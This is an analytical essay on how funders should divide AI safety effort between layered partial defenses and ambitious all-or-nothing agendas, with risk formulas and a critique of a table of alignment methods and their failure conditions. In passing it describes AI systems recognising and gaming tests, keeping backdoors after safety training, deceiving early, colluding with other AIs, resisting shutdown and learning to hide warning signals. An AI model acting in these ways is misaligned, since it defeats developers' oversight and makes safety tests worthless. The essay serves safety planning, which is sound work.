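# Many partial defenses or one all-or-nothing agenda: how to divide AI safety research effort

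## The two strategies and who argues for them

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including catastrophes that affect all of humanity. Governments, charities and AI companies fund it. Funders and research leaders have to choose between two kinds of project. Most projects would each lower the chance of a catastrophe somewhat. A few ambitious programs aim to nearly guarantee safety, but they would do so only if every part worked.

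Much of this research concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to act as people want. Definitions differ in some cases. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* counts as misaligned any behavior out of line with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent. Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), uses the word only when the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. If an AI agent burns out a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance, OpenAI's definition counts that as misalignment, while Shah and colleagues call it a mistake. They expect ordinary testing to prevent most such mistakes, and they focus their plan on harder cases, where a person or the AI itself is the adversary.

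### The terms

A *partial defense* is a method that lowers the chance of catastrophe by some fraction even if nothing else works. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and training shifts the model toward the answers they rate well. Models trained this way refuse many harmful requests, but attackers still find wordings that get past the refusals.

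A *layer* is a partial defense used alongside others, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. For example, if a model is trained to refuse dangerous requests and a second program, called a classifier, scores its outputs for danger, an attacker has to beat both.

*Defense in depth* means relying on several layers of protection instead of one highly dependable one. The usual picture of it comes from the psychologist James Reason, who in *Human error* (2000) asked doctors to stop blaming mishaps on forgetful or inattentive staff and to look at the system around them. He compared that system's defenses to slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that open, close and move. An accident gets through when the holes happen to line up. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a US health agency's glossary entry, gives the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. The slices include a convention for marking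 sides on X-rays, the surgeon's signature on the surgical site when first meeting the patient, and a check of that mark in the operating room.

DeepMind's plan against misuse also combines several partial defenses. Shah and colleagues want to guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft, train the model to refuse, monitor users, and restrict dangerous abilities to vetted customers. But someone who steals the weights can run the model where no one monitors users or vets customers. The number of defenses therefore depends on the route to misuse, and a long list of safeguards can still leave some routes with only one or two.

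A *conjunctive agenda* is a research program whose promised result needs every one of its parts to succeed. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms that people can understand, becomes one when the aim is a guarantee. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* describes the hope of doing something like a code review for models, which might provide "strong guarantees of safety", and calls the project a "big, risky bet". To get the guarantee, researchers would have to break the network into meaningful pieces, explain each piece correctly, show that the pieces account for everything the network does, and do all this on a model as large as the ones companies sell. If the pieces don't account for everything, the dangerous behavior may be in the unexplained part.

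Because one working layer is enough to stop a given harm, adding another can only help, leaving aside the resources it takes. A conjunctive agenda can't deliver what it promises if any part fails, so every extra part it needs makes success less likely.

Interpretability research can serve both strategies. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (December 2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes an example from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly fell to zero, because the model had become much better at noticing tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that correlated with test awareness. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to roughly 8%. Interpretability served here as a partial defense,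 since the method didn't require a full account of the network.

### Research that works and methods that protect

People on both sides talk about diversifying, but they often mean different things by it. Diversifying a *research portfolio*, the set of research lines that a funder, laboratory or field supports at one time, addresses uncertainty about whether a given line will produce a working method at all. Using several layers of defense addresses a different uncertainty, whether a working method will stop a given danger once it is in use.

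If a funder backs five lines of research, each with an independent one-in-five chance of producing a method that works as its inventors hoped, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67%. That figure doesn't measure how much protection a successful method gives. If two lines succeed and a company uses both methods, the funder then has to ask which dangers get past both.

A good portfolio of research projects can still produce a weak set of layered defenses if the defenses all fail in the same way. For example, five laboratories might each build a different program that reads an AI's written reasoning and flags bad intentions. Even if all five programs worked, a model that did its thinking without writing it down would get past all of them. This is a current concern because, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much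 better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that human feedback and most interpretability tools fit easily into the way companies train models today, but Scientist AI does not. Scientist AI, proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, is a system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own, and it requires a different architecture and different training. The two approaches complement each other well in a portfolio because they depend on different assumptions about the future, but nobody knows yet whether they would work in one system. Dung and Mai also see a use for keeping methods in reserve, because developers would want another kind of training ready if today's training turns out to produce models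 that resist shutdown.

Many partial defenses already exist, but it is unclear how much protection they provide. With a conjunctive agenda, most of the doubt is about whether the research will succeed, since success is supposed to provide nearly complete protection. Dung and Mai point out that protection could fall short even then, because a mathematical guarantee may rest on too narrow a formal definition of safety, or the provably safe system may perform so poorly that no one uses it.

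### How layers became the common view

Researchers long thought of alignment as a problem with a solution that someone had to find. Dung and Mai call this search for one extremely dependable technique the unitary model of AI safety. A unitary solution doesn't have to involve a conjunctive agenda, since a single technique could in principle be simple, but in practice the candidates for a very strong guarantee have come with long lists of requirements.

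The argument for spreading effort was first made about research. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) argued that because nobody knew what future AI would look like, different teams should work under different assumptions, making it more likely that "at least some of us will be right". She sorted the field by those assumptions, including whether future systems will resemble present ones, whether people should write down what a system must avoid or have it learn this from examples, and whether a system made of many separate parts is easier to keep safe than a single unified one. By this reasoning, she thought the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small, controversial group working on mathematical foundations, was quite useful because no one else was exploring its combination of assumptions. She also raised the idea of a lottery among grant proposals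 that had passed a quality check.

Krakovna expected some of the research to come to nothing. Her portfolio needed only one line of research to turn out right, not several working together as layers of defense. Anthropic's 2023 "portfolio approach" is closer to hers than to Reason's Swiss cheese model. The company described three scenarios, in which alignment is fairly easy, hard but possible, or essentially impossible, and chose research that would be useful in each. In the last scenario, the useful result would be evidence strong enough to persuade the world to stop developing dangerous AI.

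By 2023 some people were also arguing that alignment itself would turn out to be many imperfect methods used together. They compared it to engineering, where bridges are built with safety margins and redundant supports rather than to withstand every possible force. Computer security specialists, who face active attackers, also rely on overlapping protections and constant test attacks.

The companies took this up in 2025. OpenAI wrote that no single intervention was likely to be "the solution" and that it would stack safeguards so that an incident would require all of them to fail, as aerospace and nuclear engineers do. Shah and colleagues were more explicit about the tradeoff, writing that some approaches could provide more robust theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time. They found it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030, so they favored methods that developers can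 quickly add to the current training process. They plan two lines of defense against misalignment. Developers would train the model to be aligned, but still treat it as an untrusted insider by monitoring it and limiting its access.

The *International AI Safety Report*'s November 2025 update reported that developers were already combining safeguards in training, at deployment and after release. The next edition of the report, which Bengio chairs, illustrated the idea with a Swiss cheese diagram, reproduced in Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. OpenAI also added more defense in depth after incidents with a new model built for long tasks led it to pause the model's use inside the company. Staff turned the observed failures into new tests and began monitoring what a whole sequence of actions was working toward, which checking each action alone could miss.

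Wide adoption is weak evidence that the strategy is sufficient, because companies have their own reasons to like it. Most of these safeguards attach to products they already sell.

### The case for the ambitious program

Researchers never stopped seeking strong guarantees. The purest example is Guaranteed Safe AI, a program to prove mathematically that a system meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must and must not do. The two strategies have conflicted most openly in interpretability research. In December 2025 the DeepMind team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering in favor of partial gains that it could test. A year later Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic toward work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

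Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, responded to the DeepMind announcement by complaining that a generation of colleagues had adopted a "marginalist mindset" and that large parts of the field were "not even aspiring" to solve misalignment. He later decided that "marginalist" was the wrong word because it grouped people who had moved into politics with people who preferred engineering to science. One commenter replied that most progress happens through marginal approaches. Another didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment but thought major reductions in risk were still possible.

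Leo Gao of OpenAI gave the best short argument for the other side the same month, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argues that future systems will probably differ a lot from present ones, so a safeguard that works for reasons nobody understands may stop working without warning. Someone who knows why it works can at least tell which changes would break it. Commenters added that many practical methods find a warning signal and then train against it, which teaches the model to hide the signal. If so, those methods share a limitation that combining more of them will not fix.

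Another question is how much safety is enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thinks companies must make AI systems "millions of times safer" to match the level of safety people accept from nuclear reactors. The same article cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that political will and heavy investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. That would be a great achievement, but it would still fall far short of Russell's standard.

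### The case for layers, and what would settle it

The argument for partial defenses begins with the track record of safety techniques. Dung and Mai doubt that any one technique can reach the level of safety that catastrophic risks demand. They calculate that if ten methods each fail one time in ten, and fail independently, all ten will fail together one time in ten billion. On the same assumption, six such methods would supply Russell's first factor of a million. Partial defenses also help as soon as they are ready, while a guarantee must arrive before the dangerous systems do to protect anyone. One defender of ambitious interpretability research spoke of agendas that might lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, which is a long time compared with the time left before 2030.

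The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that the methods' failures are unrelated. Dung and Mai calculate that if the ten methods fail in exactly the same conditions, the chance of failure stays at one in ten. They also cite an experiment in which researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behavior, in a language model, and three standard kinds of safety training together failed to remove it. They offer this as evidence that known methods are not fully trustworthy, but it is equally evidence that three methods can miss the same thing. A capable AI that set out to defeat its safeguards might get past all of them at once, although defenders of layers reply that it would not know in advance what they were.

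Neither side's case, then, is decisive as it stands. Dung and Mai's evidence concerns the methods of today and does not show that a future program must fail. Gao grants that full understanding of neural networks "might not even be possible", and one commenter who thinks it is impossible still wants most of the work in the portfolio, because it may yield new tools. Someone with a budget has to settle more specific questions, roughly in this order:

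1. How much does each option lower the chance of catastrophe, on one scale, after counting the chance that the research fails and the time it needs?
2. Do the partial defenses fail separately, or does a single condition disable several of them?
3. If they share some failures, how low can the risk go by adding more of the same kinds, and is that low enough?
4. How many parts does the ambitious program need, how likely is each, and what remains of value if one of them fails? The work on Sonnet 4.5 suggests that interpretability leaves a good deal behind. Other programs may leave little.
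5. Can the program's product join the stack? Dung and Mai think a Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail around ordinary AI agents.
6. How should the money and people divide between the two, and what evidence should change the division?

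## Putting both options on one scale

A funder can compare the two strategies by estimating the *residual risk* of each, which is the chance of catastrophe that remains once the work is done. The estimate starts from a *baseline*, the chance of catastrophe if nobody did the work.

### The two formulas

For independent partial defenses, the residual risk is the baseline times the fraction of risk that each defense leaves:

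R = B × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Here R is the residual risk, B is the baseline risk, n is the number of defenses, and each r is the fraction of the risk that one defense leaves. A defense that would prevent one in five catastrophes has an r of 0.8.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) use the same kind of product for human extinction. They multiply the chance that a danger gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. Each chance is calculated only for cases that got past the previous barrier, so the product is exact even if the barriers share weaknesses.

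Measuring each defense alone and multiplying the results is safe only if the defenses fail independently, the condition Dung and Mai stress. If a fifth defense stops only what the first four already stop, it leaves 100% of the remaining risk, however well it did in its own test.

For a conjunctive agenda, the formula is:

R = B × (1 − f × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)

Here f is the fraction of the risk that the finished agenda would remove, m is the number of parts, and each p is the probability that one part succeeds. Multiplying the p's together gives the chance that every part succeeds. Multiplying that by f gives the fraction of risk that the agenda removes on average, counting an unfinished agenda as removing none.

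### An example with a 20% baseline

Suppose the baseline risk is 20%. Five independent defenses that each leave 80% of the risk together leave about 33% of it (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so the residual risk is about 6.6%.

An all-or-nothing agenda might have four parts, each with a 60% chance of success, and remove 95% of the risk if all four succeed. That happens about 13% of the time, so on average the agenda removes about 12% of the risk and leaves a residual risk of about 17.5%.

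The agenda does badly because it probably won't be finished. Even if the promised guarantee removed all of the risk instead of 95%, the result would improve only from 17.5% to 17.4%. To match the five defenses, each part of the agenda would need about a 92% chance of success. Changing the baseline wouldn't change the ranking, because both formulas multiply by it.

The agenda's great advantage is that it lowers the risk to 1% if all four parts are in place. A funder would need fourteen independent defenses of the same strength to get the risk that low.

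Doing both leaves a risk of about 5.7%. The agenda removes 12% of the risk whether or not the five defenses are in place, but it lowers the risk by about 2.5 percentage points on its own and by 0.8 points after the defenses, because less risk remains. A sixth independent defense would lower the risk by 1.3 points, so it would be a better use of the same resources, if such a defense exists.

### What one more step is worth

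The table adds the five defenses one at a time and separately raises the chance of success of all four parts of the agenda in five equal steps. Reductions are in percentage points.

| Defenses in use | Residual risk | Reduction from the latest defense | Chance that each part succeeds | Residual risk | Reduction from the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 4.0 | 20% | 20.0% | 0.03 |
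| 2 | 12.8% | 3.2 | 40% | 19.5% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 10.2% | 2.6 | 60% | 17.5% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 8.2% | 2.0 | 80% | 12.2% | 5.3 |
| 5 | 6.6% | 1.6 | 100% | 1.0% | 11.2 |

Economists call two things *substitutes* if having more of one makes the other less valuable, and *complements* if having more of one makes the other more valuable. Partial defenses are substitutes, and the parts of an all-or-nothing agenda are complements.

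The formulas give the same result. If a defense improves, the risk falls by the decrease in its r multiplied by B and all the other r's. Every added defense makes that product smaller. If one part of an agenda becomes more likely to succeed, the risk falls by the increase in its p multiplied by B, f and all the other p's. That product grows as the other parts improve.

Reliability engineers call this quantity Birnbaum's measure. Rausand's *Component Importance*, a set of lecture slides, defines it as the rate at which a system's reliability changes when one component's reliability changes. It is also the probability that the component is critical, meaning that, given the state of the other components, the system works if this one works and fails if it fails. A partial defense is critical when all the others fail to stop a catastrophe, which happens 41% of the time with the four others in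 the example and would happen less often with more defenses. A part of the agenda is critical when all the other parts succeed. That happens 22% of the time if the other three each have a 60% chance, and 73% of the time if they each have a 90% chance.

In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, aleximas describes a well-known economic example of complements, Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a product has value only when workers do every step well, the qualities of the steps multiply instead of adding up. A conjunctive agenda has the same structure, with research results in place of steps.

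### Spreading and concentrating

The formula alone doesn't show that a funder should spread money across partial defenses, even though each is worth less than the one before. Rausand concludes that when there are two independent components and either is enough, improving the stronger one helps more. Suppose one defense leaves 80% of the risk and another leaves 40%, so that together they leave 32%. Improving the weaker defense by ten points, so that it leaves 70%, lowers the total to 28%. The same improvement to the stronger one, so that it leaves 30%, lowers the total to 24%.

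But ten points is a much bigger relative improvement for the strong defense, and it may cost much more. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend comparing how many times a funder could halve each factor, because halving any of them halves the total. For example, a large asteroid impact would almost certainly grow from a local disaster into a global one, and there isn't much anyone could do to prevent that, so they would put the money into deflecting asteroids and securing food production instead.

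The reason to spread effort across defenses is *diminishing returns*. The first improvements to a defense usually take the least effort, so after a while the same effort achieves a bigger relative reduction in risk elsewhere. Suppose one unit of effort on a defense leaves 80% of the risk, and a second unit on the same defense lowers that only to 75%. One unit on each of two independent defenses would leave 64%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add a condition that people often forget when they cite defense in depth. Spreading tends to be best only if the total budget is fairly large, since a small budget may run out before returns on the best option fall below those on the next.

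Inside a conjunctive agenda, Rausand's rule is the reverse, and the money should go to the weakest part. If three parts each have a 90% chance of success and the fourth has 30%, raising the fourth by ten points lowers the risk by 1.4 points, while raising one of the others by the same amount lowers it by less than 0.5. A very weak part also limits how much the whole agenda can lower the risk. If one of the four parts has a 5% chance of success and nothing can improve it, the agenda would lower the risk by less than one point even if the other three were certain to succeed.

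Because the parts of an all-or-nothing agenda are complements, this formula favors concentrating money on one agenda over splitting it between two. Suppose a funder has two of these four-part agendas, independent of each other, with every part at 60%. Together they leave a risk of 15.4%. The funder can raise every part of one agenda by 30 points, or every part of both by 15. If each point costs the same, concentrating the money lowers the risk to 6.6%, while splitting it lowers the risk only to 9.8%. Splitting money between two partial defenses may still be a good use of it.

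Evaluating the parts one at a time can also mislead a funder. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker whose output is the product of the quality of each task. Automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so a firm may have to automate several at once or none. Similarly, suppose each of an agenda's four parts has a 20% chance of success. Raising one part to 90% lowers the risk by only about 0.1 points, which looks like a waste, but raising all four to 90% lowers it by 12.4 points. A grant program that judged each proposal separately could therefore reject all four parts of an agenda worth funding as a whole.

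### Whether to diversify as investors do

Some AI safety researchers argue that the field should diversify, as investors do. They accept that an individual researcher should often specialize in the most promising approach, but they argue that a whole field that does this fails if that approach fails, like an investor who makes one big bet. Their example is the safety field's early focus on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Researchers chose it partly because it is a more general framework than deep learning. Few worked on the safety of deep learning, which turned out to be at least as promising a route to powerful AI.

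An interpretability researcher objected that the analogy with finance is mistaken. Investors diversify to reduce variance, accepting a lower average return in exchange. Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe has no reason to make that trade, because only the probability of the catastrophe matters.

The objection is right. In the example, the agenda alone gives a 13% chance of a 1% risk and an 87% chance of a 20% risk, which averages to about 17.5%. Another project might bring the risk to that same average for certain. An investor offered a gamble or a sure thing with the same average would prefer the sure thing. Someone who cares only about whether the catastrophe happens should be indifferent, because it is equally likely either way.

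The case for diversifying therefore has to rest on other grounds, and the objector named two. One is that returns diminish for people as well as money. The objector expected early newcomers to a field to add increasingly more, because research is very hard to do alone, and later ones to add less. But the objector wasn't sure that safety research, which is tiny compared with machine learning as a whole, had reached the point of diminishing returns. The objector also thought it plausible that alignment work reduces the risk only once it is fully mature. In that case, the best plan would be to put all the effort into aligning the kind of AI most likely to become powerful, much as a funder should concentrate on one conjunctive agenda.

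The other ground is the value of information. A modest investment can show whether an approach deserves more, which is why the objector still thought a diverse portfolio was probably right. Information is especially valuable in a conjunctive agenda because one failed part means the whole agenda fails. Suppose the four parts cost the same and researchers can attempt them one at a time, stopping at the first failure. If each part has a 60% chance of success, the funder pays for 2.2 parts on average instead of four. That cuts the expected cost almost in half without lowering the chance of success, as long as there is time to work in sequence and everyone can recognize a failure when it happens.

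The defenders of diversification had another argument, which survives the objection. They wrote that safety depends on many factors that multiply, such as how much a safe system costs, how strong the safety culture is at the laboratory that first builds powerful AI, and whether someone else releases an unsafe version. Neglecting one factor is then like setting it to zero. This reasoning is sound for complements, and it shows that someone must work on every *necessary* factor. It doesn't show that a field should fund several competing ways to supply the same factor. Whether it should depends on diminishing returns and on what funders might learn.

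The size of the funder matters too. According to a well-known argument about charity, a small donor who cares only about results should give everything to the single best option, because a small gift hardly changes how much good the next one would do. Research grants can be an exception, because some projects are so small that a modest donation covers much of what they need. A small funder also has to consider what others are doing, because if every funder agrees on which approach looks best and funds only that one, the field ends up with one approach.

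### What could change the comparison

The example favors partial defenses, but the result depends on assumptions that evidence could overturn:

- The defenses fail independently. If all five stopped exactly the same fifth of catastrophes, the residual risk would be 16% instead of 6.6%. Researchers have begun to measure how much real safeguards overlap.
- The parts of the agenda succeed or fail independently. They might all depend on one fact, such as whether neural networks have a structure that people can understand. If so, they could succeed or fail together, and the chance of finishing would be 60% instead of 13%. The residual risk would then be 8.6%. Correlation makes layers worse and agendas better, so if both strategies were fully correlated, the agenda would win, 8.6% to 16%.
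- The estimates of strength are right. If each defense left 90% of the risk instead of 80%, the total would be 11.8%. Uncertainty that the defenses share also does damage, even when the average estimate is correct. If there were an even chance that all five leave 60% and that all five leave 100%, the residual risk would average 10.8%.
- More defenses of the same quality are always available. The formula lets the risk approach zero as the number grows, but real defenses of similar kinds may reach a floor above it.
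- An unfinished agenda is worthless. If an incomplete version still removed 10% of the risk, the agenda alone would leave 15.8% instead of 17.5%. After the five defenses, it would be worth 1.4 points instead of 0.8.
- The agenda finishes in time and developers use the result. Each of these conditions is another factor in the product. With a 70% chance of finishing before dangerous systems arrive, the agenda alone would leave 18.3%.
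- Work on one defense doesn't affect another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such interactions out of their model and give an example from pandemics, where travel restrictions could slow research on a treatment.
- The two options cost the same. Five defenses and a four-part agenda could differ in price by a factor of ten, and a funder should compare the risk that each removes per dollar, or per researcher if skilled people are scarcer than money.

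## Comparing the conditions under which methods fail

How much the five defenses in the last example lower the risk depends heavily on whether they fail under the same conditions. Before anyone has data on joint failures, a funder can roughly check for this by making a table with the methods down the side and the conditions that could defeat them across the top, then deciding for each pair whether the condition threatens the method. If one condition threatens every method, adding another method with the same weakness won't close that gap.

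Nuclear regulators have required something similar for decades. In 1969 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked reactor makers to search their designs for failures that could affect several safety systems at once. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), applies the idea to digital controls, where one hidden design flaw could disable every backup. Under the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), reviewers examine analyses that assume such a failure happens at the same time as an accident, and check whether the rest of the plant could cope. They are suspicious of backups that share a design, run identical copies of software, or depend on each other in ways nobody has identified. These analyses don't need an estimate of how likely the shared failure is, which the NRC says traditional design analysis can't supply.

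Dung and Mai made a table of this kind for AI alignment and knew of no earlier one. Dung told Foom, a science journalism site, that there had been little systematic thinking about what defense in depth means for AI. Dung was also concerned that the work had fallen to two academics, even though several leading AI companies say they follow the principle.

The paper compares ten methods that each fail 10% of the time with a single technique that fails 1% of the time. Together, the ten fail far less often than the single technique if their failures are independent, but ten times as often if they are perfectly correlated.

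### The methods and the conditions

The seven techniques come from four influential families: learning from feedback, helping people oversee systems more capable than themselves, changing a model's internal workings, and designing systems to be safe from the start.

- **Human feedback.** This is reinforcement learning from people's ratings, now a default step in training many models.
- **AI feedback.** Another AI model does some or all of the rating, following a set of written principles.
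- **Weak-to-strong generalization.** A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model ends up doing the task better than the supervisor can.
- **Debate.** Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and training rewards whichever one convinces a human judge, on the assumption that the truth is easier to argue for.
- **Representation engineering.** Researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that go with concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them to change its behavior.
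- **Scientist AI.** This is the system without goals of its own that Bengio and colleagues proposed.
- **Iterated amplification.** A person splits a hard task into easier ones for weak AI systems, training turns their combined skill into a stronger system, and the cycle repeats.

For the columns, Dung and Mai looked for conditions that could defeat methods of very different kinds. They left out weaknesses peculiar to one family, such as the possibility that falsehoods are as easy to argue for as truths, which matters mainly to debate. They chose seven conditions:

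- **Unpaid safety tax.** Developers can't or won't accept the cost of the safe method, which is usually lost performance.
- **Extreme or sudden capability gains.** AI passes the level up to which the method works, or improves in unexpected jumps.
- **Early deception.** Models learn early in their development to pretend that they share human goals.
- **Collusion.** AI systems that are supposed to check or train one another work together against people.
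- **Emergent misalignment.** Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many unrelated areas.
- **Hard evaluation.** Judging a piece of work isn't much easier than producing it.
- **Dangerous generalization.** A model behaves well in situations like those in its training and badly in others.

The table gives their judgments. "Yes" marks a failure mode, meaning a condition under which there is a non-negligible chance that the method doesn't provide safety. The totals count only the yeses.

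| Method | Unpaid safety tax | Capability gains | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalization | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Debate | ? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
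| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Yes | ? | No | ? | No | No | No | 1 |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| Methods affected | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 | |

Human feedback fails when AI systems are very capable because people can't reward true statements if they can't tell which ones are true. It is safe from collusion between AI systems because only people give the ratings. Debate should still work when AI systems are far beyond human ability, but at some level people may be unable to follow the arguments, just as gorillas couldn't judge a debate between humans. Researchers apply representation engineering after a model has acquired its abilities, so a model that has already learned to deceive might trick it.

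### What the table shows

No condition makes all seven methods fail, but a company uses only some of them. The three inexpensive ones (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization) fit how companies train models today, and they share five of the seven failure modes. Every condition that threatens human feedback also threatens the other two. By this analysis, a company that already uses human feedback wouldn't eliminate any of its failure modes by adding both, though it might make failure less likely when those conditions hold.

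Debate and representation engineering are a much better pair because only one condition, dangerous generalization, threatens both. Dung and Mai therefore recommend much more research on fitting debate into ordinary training, with representation engineering added on top. They knew of no highly capable general system trained with debate, and they called it an open question whether debate works in practice. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) has since reported experiments that support the claim in its title. Collusion between the debaters would still defeat the method.

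According to Dung and Mai, Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest failure modes but the highest safety tax. A Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a person to split up every task. Private laboratories are unlikely to accept these drawbacks for fear of falling behind, so Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might pursue these methods instead. They favor Scientist AI because it doesn't depend on human labeling and has no obvious performance ceiling.

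Dangerous generalization could cause six of the seven methods to fail, more than any other condition in the table. Dung and Mai call it one of the most pressing research areas in the field.

Looking for full columns isn't quite enough, because two conditions can hold at once. No single condition threatens both representation engineering and Scientist AI, but two together could defeat both. If developers don't accept the safety tax, nobody builds Scientist AI, and early deception could then defeat representation engineering. This combination is realistic, because the paper predicts that private laboratories will refuse the tax.

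Collusion threatens debate, and early deception threatens representation engineering. These conditions are likely to occur together, because systems that are already deceiving people have a reason to cooperate in doing it. Dung and Mai count debate as safe from deception because of a formal result that honest strategies win, but that result holds only under idealized assumptions. If both debaters are deceptive and want the same outcome, neither has much reason to expose the other.

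An intelligent attacker makes the problem worse. OscarD (2025) points out in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* that such an attacker can probe every layer and aim at the weakest point of each. An attacker can also sometimes bring about the conditions that a table lists as things that may or may not happen.

### Where the paper disagrees with itself

The written argument in Dung and Mai's paper doesn't match its table in three places. These mismatches appeared in the October 2025 preprint and remain in the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026.

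1. The table clears iterated amplification on early deception and collusion. The text says that systems trained this way may be prone to both, because AIs working on different parts of a task could deceive people or collude. The discussion at the end also names only debate and Scientist AI as exempt from early deception.
2. The table has a question mark for Scientist AI on capability gains. The text concludes that this is a failure mode, because goals might emerge by themselves in a sufficiently capable system, and because even a chatbot without goals could manipulate people or help someone misuse it.
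3. The discussion says that early deception is the only failure mode of representation engineering. The table and the earlier text add dangerous generalization, because training a model against signs of deception may teach it to deceive better. The discussion also gives the method a moderate safety tax, although the text calls it a low-cost procedure and the table has no tax problem for it.

The text gives reasons and the table doesn't, so it makes sense to follow the text in all three cases. Iterated amplification then has four failure modes instead of two, and Scientist AI has two and one question mark. Representation engineering still has two, the same number as Scientist AI, and costs much less. It ties with iterated amplification even in the uncorrected table. The finding that the expensive methods have the fewest failure modes is therefore weaker than it looks.

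Neither the finding about the inexpensive methods nor the recommendation to combine debate with representation engineering depends on any of the disputed entries, although debate and representation engineering share one gap.

### Shared conditions and simultaneous failure

The Foom article reports that in some foreseeable scenarios the usual safety methods "all tend to fail simultaneously". This claim is stronger than what Dung and Mai show. They count a condition as a failure mode for a method if the method has a non-negligible chance of failing under it, so a method that fails 5% of the time and one that fails 95% of the time could both get a "yes". Two methods with a "yes" in the same column might rarely fail on the same occasion.

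Suppose some condition holds 10% of the time. When it does, each of two methods fails half the time, and otherwise each fails 2% of the time. Suppose also that the methods fail independently of each other both when the condition holds and when it doesn't. Each method then fails 6.8% of the time overall. Because the same condition affects both methods, they fail together 2.5% of the time. That is more than five times the 0.46% we would get if their failures were independent overall, but much less than the 6.8% we would get if they always failed together.

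Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out the mathematics of this for software. They illustrated it with an experiment in which computer science students looked for planted faults in two simulated railway signaling programs. Some students checked the code by reading it, and others tested the program by running it. The researchers then sorted the faults into two kinds, depending on whether the code involved labels for a train's route over sections of track. The result is a table like the one above, with measured probabilities in place of yes and no:

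| Kind of fault | Share of all faults | Missed by code checking | Missed by testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involves route labels | 25% | 70% | 29% |
| Other | 75% | 33% | 55% |

By Dung and Mai's standard, all four entries would be "yes", because each method has a substantial chance of missing each kind of fault. But the two methods complement each other very well, because each tends to be strong where the other is weak. Littlewood and colleagues calculated that one round of each would miss 18.9% of the faults, slightly less than the 20.6% expected if the methods failed independently. A funder who saw only the yeses would wrongly conclude that the methods duplicate each other.

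The same experiment shows that broad conditions make repeating a method look more useful than it is. If we know only the two kinds of fault, a second round of code checking appears to leave 20.7% of the faults, but the calculation from individual faults gives 24.4%. The first estimate is too low because some faults within each kind are much harder to spot than others, and the second checker tends to miss the ones that the first checker missed. A condition such as "dangerous generalization" is very broad, so two methods that both fail under it might fail on the same behaviors or on entirely different ones.

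An obvious improvement would be to replace each "yes" with a rough probability and estimate how likely each condition is. A likely condition with yeses in half its column may matter more than an unlikely one with yeses in all of it. Dung and Mai give neither kind of estimate, and they describe their analysis as highly exploratory and uncertain. But overlap is hard to quantify without data, even in nuclear engineering, which has worked on the problem for half a century. The NRC points its reviewers to a method for scoring how diverse a set of systems is, but warns that nobody has benchmarked it and that it shouldn't be the only basis for calling a design diverse enough.

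### The missing rows and columns

All seven techniques work through training or design. Dung and Mai leave out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance controls to keep the analysis focused, but they add that these methods are promising parts of a defense in depth because they differ so much from the ones in the table. The table therefore doesn't show whether a company's full set of safeguards has a common gap. It covers roughly the first of Google DeepMind's two lines of defense, training the model to be aligned, and leaves out the second, treating the model as an untrusted insider.

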